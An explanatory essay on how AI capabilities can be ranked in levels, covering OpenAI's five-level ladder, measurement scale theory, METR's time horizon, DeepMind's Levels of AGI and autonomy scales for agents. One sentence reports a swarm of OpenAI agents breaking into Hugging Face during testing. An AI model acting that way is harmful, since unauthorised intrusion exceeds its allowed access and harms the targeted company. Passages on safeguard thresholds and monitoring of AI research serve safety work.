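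OpenAI already had capable agents by then, so the case does not show that the company reached level 4 before level 3. An older, smaller case comes closer to showing this. The video on o1 describes a mathematics professor who got a new and correct proof from o1-mini, a smaller version of the model, in 43 seconds and thought it more elegant than the human proof. This was in 2024, when Altman still placed level 3 in the future. It is only an anecdote, and one elegant proof is hardly an invention in the usual sense. But OpenAI's document requires only that an AI "can aid in invention". If the proof meets that standard, o1-mini reached level 4 before OpenAI had, by Altman's account, reached level 3.

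Whether there are examples of agents that are not reasoners depends on how level 3 is defined. In the answer in which he claimed level 2, Altman also cited older OpenAI systems, including a robotic hand and a program that played the video game Dota. Both could act but not converse, so under the document's wording they would be on level 3 without having passed level 1. However, they never did several days of work for a user, so they would not meet Bloomberg's definition.

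Among OpenAI's language models, reasoning came before long independent work. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said in the interview *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026) that many people had realized at the start of 2026 that agents could do long, meaningful work in their professions. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", which OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes as always-on agents that can keep working across complex projects. This sequence supports Altman's forecast that level 2 would lead to level 3, but it is only one company's history and partly reflects what OpenAI decided to build first.

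No clear case exists yet of an AI organization that cannot innovate. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, which shows that many agents can take part in one operation. But an organization also has ongoing work. Even a small taxi company has to keep cars on the road, pay drivers and answer complaints every week.

### One scale of delegated work

The best defence of the ladder is that its five names label amounts of a single quantity, the largest unit of work that someone can hand over to an AI system. A chatbot gives a reply, a reasoner solves a problem, an agent completes a task of several days, an innovator produces an invention, and an organization runs an enterprise. This reading gives the ladder the principle of division it otherwise lacks, so "agent" and "organization" can mark levels on the same scale even if they are different types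 of thing.

It also gives a reason for part of the order. Longer work offers more chances to fail, so a system that can handle a long task can usually handle a short one of the same kind. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, as in the earlier invoice example, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step will almost never complete 1,000 steps. At 99.99%, it would succeed about 90% of the time. The video's author had a similar concern in 2024 and would not trust an o1 agent with a credit card unless it was 99.99% accurate.

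The reading fails at level 4, because an invention is not a fixed amount of work. The professor's proof took 43 seconds, while an agent could spend a week filing invoices without producing anything new. The unit distance result could be counted as the one problem the user handed over or as the 80 years that mathematicians had left it unsolved. OpenAI would have to choose a unit, such as the time a skilled person would need, and "innovator" would then have no fixed position on the scale.

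Level 5 has a different problem. A task has a result that someone can judge, but an enterprise continues indefinitely, and whoever runs it needs authority as well as capability, for instance to sign contracts and spend money. The gap below this level is also wide. *The future of the firm*, an essay in which two OpenAI employees, Asirvatham and Mokski, give their own views, considers how AI might enter a firm's hierarchy beneath, beside and between people. An AI system that held three positions in an otherwise human firm would do more than one agent's task and less than an organization's work, and none of the five levels covers it.

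### A product roadmap

The levels can also be read as OpenAI's plan to build a chatbot, then a reasoner, then agents, and so on. The steps in a plan don't have to be the same kind of thing. A baker, for example, can plan to perfect a loaf, buy an oven and open a shop. The steps can also overlap, because each product can include the earlier ones. This reading fits Bloomberg's report that OpenAI might adjust the levels over time, and it fits the order in which the company's chatbots, reasoning models and agents appeared.

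But a plan doesn't measure performance, and Altman's statements about o1 were claims about performance. Others should be able to test a claim such as "we have reached human-level problem-solving", whereas "we have launched our second product" is only a fact about a company. A roadmap also gives no way to compare developers, since a rival that built agents first would only be following a different plan. Chen said that a research roadmap should be stable at the highest level while its sequence can change, which is sensible management, but a scale of measurement needs a fixed order.

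### The ladder as facets

Each of the five levels contains at least one attribute worth recording. Treating each attribute as a separate facet of an AI system would remove the confusion.

| Facet | What to record | Original level |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Whether users work with the system through conversation, other software or both | 1 |
| Reasoning | Performance in a named field, compared with a stated reference group and under stated conditions | 2 |
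| Task length | The longest task it completes reliably, in hours of a skilled person's work | 3 |
| Autonomy | Whether a person approves each action, checks only the result or does neither | 3 |
| Novelty | Whether its best results in a named field were already known or are new to that field | 4 |
| Range of work | Whether it can do one task, all the tasks of one role, or those of several roles together | 5 |

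Level 3 needs two facets because task length is a capability, while autonomy depends on the deployment. OpenAI lists access permissions and action approval among the user's controls for dots. The table omits authority because an employer grants it for a particular deployment.

Ratings of reasoning and novelty need to name a field, because models perform better in some fields than in others. Chen explained that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, works best where an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics. It is harder to apply to creative writing, where two experts can disagree completely about the same text. A system could therefore qualify as an innovator in geometry but write mediocre novels, and a single level would hide this difference.

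On these facets, the unit distance model has an exceptional result for reasoning and a new result in discrete geometry. Its range of work can't be rated until someone tests it on other tasks. For a dot that handles routine correspondence, autonomy and task length matter most, and novelty hardly matters. Neither system ranks above the other, and a buyer who needs one of them would learn little from a number between one and five.

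This description is longer than a ladder of levels and gives no single summary number, but it doesn't rule out a ladder. If many systems always became able to do long tasks before they could produce novel results, and produced novel results before they could do a wide range of work, that order would be a discovery about AI and could justify ranking the three abilities. The professor's 43-second proof, if typical, would be evidence against the order OpenAI chose.

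## When can capabilities be ranked in levels?

The level numbers on a capability ladder can support different conclusions, depending on how they were assigned. "Level 4" might mean only that a system differs in kind from one on level 2. It might also mean that the system is more advanced, or that it has twice as much of some quantity. Each of these claims needs more evidence than the one before.

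### Four types of scale

In the 1930s a committee of British scientists debated for seven years whether it was possible to measure human sensation, and failed to agree. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, traced the disagreement to the meaning of the word "measurement". He defined measurement broadly as assigning numbers to things according to a rule, and distinguished four types of scale that result from different rules.

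| Scale | Changes that leave its meaning intact | Example | What it lets one say about two AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Swapping any labels | Numbers on football shirts | They are of the same kind, or of different kinds |
| Ordinal | Any renumbering that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | One is more advanced |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | The gap between them equals the gap between two others |
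| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length | One has twice as much of the attribute |

Inches and centimetres are equally good units of length, so a sound conclusion about length should hold in both. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement*, explains that Stevens generalised this idea into a rule that researchers should use only statistics that stay the same under every legitimate change of numbers.

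OpenAI's five levels are an ordinal scale at best. Squaring their numbers gives levels 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, which are in the same order and fit the definitions just as well. But squaring changes the ratio of the fourth level to the second from two to four. The claim that "level 4 is twice level 2" is therefore meaningless, because it describes only the numbering. The claim that a developer made as much progress between levels 1 and 2 as between levels 2 and 3 is meaningless for the same reason.

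Means also require equal intervals. Stevens wrote that means computed on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that its steps differ in size. He would still allow them, since psychologists often got fruitful results this way, but he advised caution about the conclusions. The median doesn't require equal intervals, because the middle case stays in the middle under any renumbering that keeps the order.

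Test scores are numerical, but like levels, they can rank AI systems without showing how much more capable one is than another. A system that answers 80 questions correctly has answered twice as many as one that answers 40, but the second 40 questions may be much harder than the first. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about the speed of AI progress need an interval scale of capability, and that none exists. On any benchmark, a small difference in score could reflect a large difference in capability, or the reverse. Lewis still accepts benchmarks as evidence of order, because higher scores usually indicate a better system.

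Some statisticians reject Stevens's typology as a guide to method. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that its users never dealt with the early criticisms and ignore later developments in data analysis. The same numbers can also support different conclusions for different questions. The number on a raffle ticket is only a label, but if the organizers sell tickets in sequence from 1, someone holding ticket 143 can infer that they have sold at least 143. This is a good reason not to choose statistics mechanically, but anyone who wants to say that level 4 is twice level 2 would still have to explain what there is twice as much of.

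### Cumulative scales

A scale can be ordinal without being cumulative, because an ordinal scale needs only an order. The sociologist Louis Guttman developed a test for cumulative scales in the 1940s while studying attitude questionnaires. On a perfect cumulative scale, you can work out a person's result on every item from their total score. For example, if pupils always learn addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in that order, a pupil who has learned exactly three of them can't divide.

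Real data rarely fit perfectly, so Guttman measured how closely they fit:

coefficient of reproducibility = 1 − (errors ÷ total responses)

An error is a pass or fail that would have to change for a system's results to fit the cumulative pattern. By convention, a scale needs a coefficient of at least 0.90.

Suppose that a laboratory tests ten systems against OpenAI's five levels, which gives 50 passes and fails. The results below are invented.

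| Systems | Levels passed | Errors per system | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 reasoning models | 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 language-model agents | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 mathematical models that cannot take actions | 1, 2, 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 robotic hands | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 automated chemistry laboratories | 3, 4 | 2 | 4 |

Each mathematical model has one error, because it would fit the ladder if it failed level 4. Each automated laboratory has two, because it would fit only if it failed levels 3 and 4 or passed levels 1 and 2. The coefficient is 1 − 8/50 = 0.84, so the ladder fails. It also fails with the levels in any other order, since the best order, which starts with taking actions, reaches only 0.88.

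The coefficient depends on which systems the laboratory tests. The robotic hands and automated laboratories, which cannot converse, account for six of the eight errors. Without them, two errors remain in 30 results, and the coefficient rises to 0.93. The same ladder can therefore be cumulative for language models but not for AI systems in general.

Levels that no system passes also raise the coefficient. None of the ten systems passes level 5, so that level adds ten results and no errors. Without it, the coefficient falls to 0.80. If the laboratory added five more such levels, the coefficient would be 1 − 8/100 = 0.92, and the ladder would succeed without having become any more accurate. It also helps to compare the coefficient with the accuracy of a simple guess. Someone who predicted the most common result on each level, without knowing anything about the individual systems, would be right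 34 times out of 50. The author also has to state how they count errors, because a stricter rule, under which a system that passed two levels should have passed levels 1 and 2, gives 16 errors in this table instead of 8.

Even a high coefficient does not show that the levels are amounts of a single ability. Walking, reading and driving form a nearly perfect cumulative scale because most people learn them in that order, but they are different abilities.

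### Ranking systems with uneven profiles

When systems have separate levels on several abilities, one of them clearly outranks another only if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. Mathematicians call this a partial order, because it leaves some pairs unranked. Consider three systems with levels from 1 to 5 on three abilities:

| System | Reasoning | Memory | Vision |
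|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Both A and B outrank C. Neither A nor B outranks the other, since A is better at reasoning and B is better at vision. Ranking them requires deciding how much each ability matters. A firm that handles difficult contract disputes might give reasoning a weight of 50%, memory 30% and vision 20%, in which case A scores 3.6 and B scores 3.2. A firm that processes scanned paper invoices might swap the weights of reasoning and vision, in which case B scores 3.5 and A scores 2.4. Both firms use the same ability scores and differ only in the weights. C comes last in both cases, and no positive weights could put it ahead of A or B.

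Equal weights are also a choice, and they don't remove the problem of unequal steps between levels. With equal weights, B's average is 3.33 and A's is 3. But if level 5 is so far above level 4 that it should count as 8, A's average becomes 4 and A ranks above B.

The more abilities a profile covers, the fewer pairs of systems can be ranked. If abilities varied independently and never tied, one of two randomly chosen systems would outrank the other a quarter of the time on three abilities, but only once in 256 times on nine, the number in the OECD's scheme. Real abilities tend to improve together, so clear rankings are more common than this, particularly between an old model and its successor. They are less common between current rivals. Anthropic describes its Claude Fable 5.2 as better than its Opus 5.5 on almost every capability it tested. But TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026)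 points out that in Anthropic's own table, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench by 53.9% to 51.4%. Unless that difference is due to chance, ranking Fable 5.2 above Carbon requires a judgement about how much AutomationBench matters.

### Percentiles and described difficulty

A level on a single ability also needs an anchor, which is something outside the scale that defines the level. The anchor can be a comparison with people or a description of the tasks that a system at that level can do.

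Comparison with people depends heavily on the reference group. Suppose that an AI system scores 70 out of 100 on a bookkeeping test. All adults average 50, with a standard deviation of 15, while bookkeepers average 75, with a standard deviation of 10. If both groups' scores follow a normal distribution, the results are:

- **All adults:** (70 − 50) ÷ 15 = 1.33 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 91% of them.
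- **Bookkeepers:** (70 − 75) ÷ 10 = 0.5 standard deviations below average, which is better than about 31% of them.

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI puts "Competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults and "Expert" at the 90th. With those cut-offs, a score of 70 would be Expert compared with all adults but below Competent compared with bookkeepers. The choice of comparison group matters most for rare skills. Someone who knows a few hundred words of Finnish is above the 99th percentile of all adults at Finnish, but could not translate a contract.

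Percentiles are also ordinal. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile of these bookkeepers takes about 2.5 more points, while moving from the 89th to the 99th takes about 11. Once a system is better than everyone in the group, its percentile cannot rise further. Chess programs passed that point long ago and have improved a great deal since.

Described difficulty avoids these problems because the standard does not depend on how well people perform. O*NET's example of arguing a case before the Supreme Court stays at 85 on its speaking scale however well the average lawyer speaks. A system can also outrank its rivals and still fall short of a fixed standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work tasks at the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that top Epoch's general index of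 capabilities.

Descriptions also have weaknesses. The OECD requires "robust and reliable" performance, but two raters may disagree about whether a system meets that standard. The order of the examples also reflects what people find difficult, but for a robot, greeting tourists in a noisy airport might be harder than composing a legal argument. Some researchers therefore rate how much of an ability each test question requires, and check whether AI systems do worse as the ratings rise.

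### METR's time horizon

A continuous measure removes the need to divide progress into steps. The best-known example for AI is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent has a given chance of completing. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours refer to the person's working time, not the agent's, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

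For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two figures imply a *β* of about 0.58, and so a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task. A user who can retry failed tasks could therefore give the model much longer tasks than a user who needs reliable results.

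The latest values come from METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

Duration is measured on a ratio scale, so one horizon can be 27 times another, but it doesn't follow that one model is 27 times as capable as the other. METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so going from one hour to two looks the same as going from ten to twenty. This is a convenient way to display growth, but Lewis thinks nobody can say whether the two improvements are equally large.

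The time tasks take people also does not perfectly rank their difficulty for AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length made some of these tasks much harder for it than others.

The horizon also depends on the set of tasks. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and changed its testing software. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, so the ratio between them rose from 16 to 59. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to random variation. The seven models for which it lists both estimates stayed in the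 same order, so in this case the ranking was much more robust than the ratios between horizons.

The human times are another source of uncertainty. METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks in that version and estimated the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, which suggests that the trend is robust to errors in the human times. However, the analysis did not vary the choice of tasks, which had changed the doubling time by about 20% in METR's own revision.

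The measured length of a task also depends on the reference group. METR's professionals have about five years' experience on average, but they come to each task with little background, like new hires. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports an estimate that an expert in the task's field might be up to ten times faster. A task that METR rates at four hours could then take such an expert as little as 24 minutes.

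The largest gap is between METR's tasks and ordinary work. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes them as contrived because they involve no cooperation and mistakes seldom have consequences. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and found that agents did worse on messier ones. Its November update added tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

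Data from AI companies show how much the choice of tasks matters. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, compared with four hours on METR's tasks for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A horizon of 27 hours on well-specified software tasks and one of a few hours on a company's everyday research can both be correct, so Naam goes too far in concluding that METR's chart is wrong. Either figure should be quoted together with the tasks it describes.

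Other continuous measures have similar limits. METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human workers achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six models in the first trial, which used a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Like the time horizon, these figures apply to a particular kind of work. Perplexity, which OpenAI favours for safety thresholds, depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into units, rather than on a set of tasks. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of the progress in that period came after the first stage of training.

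### When to use steps

Levels are easiest to justify when cut-offs on one measured quantity define them. If level 1 starts at a time horizon of one hour, level 2 at eight hours and level 3 at forty hours, every system at level 3 has also passed the cut-offs for levels 1 and 2. The order of the levels then needs no further justification, but the choice of cut-offs still does.

A good reason to set a cut-off is that someone has to make a decision there. A doctor may treat any fever above 39 °C without believing that the illness changes at that temperature. Some effects of AI are abrupt even when capability grows smoothly. For example, a firm whose software can do 27 of a billing clerk's 28 tasks still needs a person for the last one. Levels can also prevent false precision. In METR's January figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes (confidence interval 170 to 729) and GPT-5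 had one of 214 minutes (117 to 480). Because these intervals overlap, placing both models on the same level would fairly summarize what METR knew.

Anthropic uses a cut-off of this kind to decide when it needs stronger safeguards. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two parts. AI capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the automation of that research must be a plausible cause. By the time it reaches this point, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

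It is hard to tell when a company has crossed such a threshold. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and estimated that progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That range runs from some way below the threshold to well above it. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thought it had probably done so already. A threshold meant to trigger action therefore needs a second rule, fixed in advance, for how likely it must be that a developer has crossed it before the safeguards become compulsory.

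## Should performance, breadth and autonomy be separate scales?

Levels based on one measured quantity are easy to order, but they leave out everything else about a system. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023, revised 2025), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed three scales instead: performance, breadth (which they call generality) and autonomy. They wanted to give researchers, companies and regulators a common language for comparing AI systems and assessing their risks.

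### Six principles for defining AGI

Morris and colleagues examined nine existing definitions and tests of AGI, from Alan Turing's imitation game to OpenAI's charter. They concluded that a useful definition should follow six principles:

1. It concerns what a system can do, not the process behind it. An AGI would not have to be conscious or think as people do.
2. It covers both generality and performance. A language model that attempts all kinds of mathematics and programming but is often wrong is general, but does not perform well enough.
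3. It includes cognitive and metacognitive tasks but does not require physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help.
4. It depends on a system's potential, not its deployment. Otherwise a law against using a system could stop it from counting as AGI.
5. The tests use realistic tasks that people value for economic, social or artistic reasons, even if these are harder to score automatically.
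6. It describes a path with several levels, each with its own tests and risks, and not a single endpoint.

### The grid of performance and generality

The grid has six rows for performance and two columns for generality. Its examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not rated | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
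| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet |

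A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at mathematics and most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues classed them as Emerging AGI. They want developers to publish the levels a system reaches on different tasks, because a single rating could hide, for example, that it had become good at chemical engineering before it could reason well about ethics, an order they consider dangerous.

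On the grid, some disputes about AGI become differences over which level the term refers to. Two researchers who argued in 2023 that AGI already existed were in effect describing Emerging AGI. OpenAI's charter definition is closer to Exceptional AGI, and many older definitions are closest to Competent AGI.

### Gaps in the performance scale

Level 1 compares a system with unskilled people, while levels 2 to 4 compare it with adults who have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults because a test of English writing, for example, should compare a system with people who are literate and fluent in English. They do not explain why level 1 uses unskilled people instead, although this does give weak early systems a place on the scale.

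The change leaves two gaps. A program that translates Finnish better than 30% of the people who know the language is far more than "somewhat better" than someone who knows no Finnish, but it is not yet Competent. A program that is worse than an unskilled person has no level, because level 0 is for things that are not AI. Both gaps would disappear if level 1 included every AI system below the 50th percentile of skilled adults.

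Level 0 does not belong on a scale of performance. Morris and colleagues put calculator software there because of how it works, contrary to their own principle of judging systems by their capabilities rather than their processes. The science journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes pocket calculators as superhuman but narrow, which would put them at level 5.

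The examples in "Levels of AGI" don't always follow its definitions. The paper rates DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But Expert means the 90th percentile of skilled adults, so the comparison should be with illustrators.

DALL-E 2 also shows that the principles of potential and realism can conflict. Morris and colleagues think it may be only Competent in practice, because most users find it hard to write good prompts. A test with professional prompt writers would come closer to its potential but be less realistic than a test with ordinary users, and could produce a different level.

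### How many tasks make a system general?

Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance, so nobody can measure it without first choosing that level. Suppose that testers try two systems on the same 100 tasks:

| System | Emerging or better | Competent or better | Expert or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 tasks | 70 tasks | 40 tasks |
| B | 98 tasks | 92 tasks | 5 tasks |

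If "most tasks" means more than half, both systems are Competent AGI. If it means at least 90%, B is still Competent but A falls to Emerging, even though A performs at expert level on eight times as many tasks. The three counts are more informative than a rating under either definition.

Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They leave the exact figure to future research. They also leave the set of tasks open, because nobody can list everything a general system might do and because they want people from many disciplines and organizations to help choose the tasks. They propose a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks.

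These are good reasons not to fix a test in a position paper, but without one, any rating in the general column is an estimate. Morris and colleagues write that a critic can show a system is not AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. The number of tasks needed depends on the pass share, which they don't specify. If it were 90%, the critic would have to find failures on more than a tenth of the benchmark. A living benchmark would also make ratings harder to compare over time, because a system could lose its level when testers added harder tasks.

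Competent AGI is a higher standard than its name suggests, because a system that matched the average skilled adult on most cognitive tasks would have a range of skills that no single person has. An average lawyer, for example, may know no Finnish and little chemistry.

### Why capability does not determine autonomy

The third scale, autonomy, describes how people and an AI system work together. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible or likely to succeed.

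| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Capability that would probably unlock it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1. Tool | A human controls the task and automates minor parts | Using a grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | AI plays a substantial part, but only when a human calls on it | Summarizing a set of documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
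| 3. Collaborator | Human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | AI leads, and a human gives guidance or does parts of the task | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | AI is fully autonomous | An autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

According to Morris and colleagues, capability does not determine autonomy because designers and users still choose how to work with a system. Even if fully self-driving cars were common, driving schools and examiners would need cars that people can drive. Some people would drive for pleasure, and others would have to drive when sensors failed in extreme weather. The same AGI could therefore have different levels of autonomy in different settings.

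The choice also affects risk. Morris and colleagues associate tools with the loss of human skills, and agents with misalignment and the concentration of power. A regulator who knew only a model's capability level would not know which of these risks to expect.

General systems can be used at some autonomy levels with a lower overall performance rating than narrow systems need, because their performance varies across tasks. An Emerging AGI may already be Competent or Expert at the task for which someone wants a consultant.

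The capability levels said to unlock each level of autonomy are forecasts, and the forecast for agents was probably too high. In 2023 autonomous personal assistants did not exist, and Morris and colleagues thought they would probably need Exceptional AGI. OpenAI launched its always-on dots three years later, when even analysts who called the company's best model AGI thought the model was barely competent. Dots are an imperfect counterexample, since users can require them to ask for approval. But full autonomy takes little capability when the task is simple, as with a thermostat that controls a heating system for months without help. The capability needed for a level of autonomy therefore depends on the task, which a single rating for each level cannot show.

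The names also cause confusion, because "Expert" is both level 3 for performance and level 4 for autonomy. Grammarly is an Expert on the performance scale, but a grammar checker used to revise a letter is a tool on the autonomy scale. If a hospital asks for an "expert" system, a supplier cannot tell whether it wants excellent results or a system that takes the lead.

Most of the autonomy levels are named after human roles. Morris and colleagues described styles of interaction because they thought earlier scales focused too much on how much control designers give to computers. Their definitions mostly depend on who directs the work, so the levels are more consistent than their names. The names can still mislead, because a human consultant may work unsupervised for weeks, while an AI "consultant" acts only when someone calls on it.

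Level 5 mixes autonomy with other attributes. Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous AI acts in line with human intentions and knows when to consult people. Knowing when to ask is a metacognitive ability, which they also count towards generality. A system that runs without supervision but never asks for help when it should is autonomous in the ordinary sense, yet it fits level 5 poorly.

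### Earlier scales of automation

Engineers had the same difficulty keeping autonomy separate from other attributes. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied underwater machines that people operate remotely with a computer's help, and proposed ten levels of automation. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 5 it carries out an action if the operator approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the operator stops it in time.

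The higher levels are divided on a different basis. At levels 7 to 9, the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ only in when it reports to the operator. It always reports at level 7, reports on request at level 8, and decides whether to report at level 9. At level 10, it also decides whether to do the job at all. The scale therefore combines control with transparency, although a designer can vary them independently. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

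Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function, which classification theory would call a facet, has its own level of automation. In a billing office, for example, software might collect and check every purchase order by itself, leave a clerk to decide the charge, and then send the invoice automatically. A single level for the whole office would not show where a person makes the decision.

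The best-known levels of automation are those for cars, from the engineering association SAE International. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's AI agents by risk, cites them as proof that such levels can support regulation and industry practice. Morris and colleagues also took them as a model.

The SAE levels classify how a person and a system divide the task of driving:

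- At level 0 the human does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- At level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both. The human must supervise all the time.
- At level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but the human must take over when it asks.
- At level 4 the system needs no human to take over, but it still works only under certain conditions.
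- At level 5 it can drive wherever and whenever a human driver could.

These levels do not measure driving skill. A slow shuttle that runs unattended on one fixed route is at level 4, while a car that steers smoothly through heavy motorway traffic is at level 2 if its driver has to supervise. The manufacturer assigns the level according to how it designed the system, so a level 2 car stays at level 2 even if its driver falls asleep.

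Level 5 differs from level 4 only in breadth. Neither system needs a human while it is driving, but a level 5 system can drive in more conditions. A robotaxi company that expanded from one city to a hundred would move towards level 5 without making its cars any more independent in the first city. Morris and colleagues rate performance separately and estimate that a level 5 car would be an Exceptional or Superhuman narrow AI.

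### Autonomy as the user's role

More recent scales describe software agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts these scales by whether they measure an agent's task performance, its role or its user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its levels on the user's role, and defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement.

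| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and work, and can take over from the agent at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives expertise and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Helps when the agent is stuck, and approves important actions |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off |

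To show that these levels are a design choice, Feng and colleagues imagine one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request. A user asks for help understanding the economic effects of generative AI. At level 1, the user does the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarizes pages on request. At level 3, the agent writes the report but asks what the user wants from it. At level 4, it chooses a format and asks only for confirmation, and at level 5, it delivers a finished report without asking anything.

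The two sets of role names are easy to confuse because a consultant is an AI that a person consults in DeepMind's scheme, but a person whom an AI consults in Feng and colleagues' newer one. At DeepMind's highest level, a fully autonomous agent still consults people when appropriate, whereas a level 5 agent in the newer scheme has no way to receive their advice. An agent that worked alone for a week and then asked one good question could be at level 5 on DeepMind's scale and level 3 or 4 on the other. Writers who give an autonomy level therefore need to name the scale.

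Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it may process figures all day without supervision. An agent with many tools has more agency, but it is less autonomous if it asks its user before every important step. DeepMind's three scales do not cover which tools and permissions a system has, although these limit the harm it can do.

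Measuring autonomy separately from capability is harder than defining it separately. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If it scores below a chosen threshold, the testers repeat the tasks with increasing help from a user. The agent's autonomy level depends on the least help it needs to reach the threshold.

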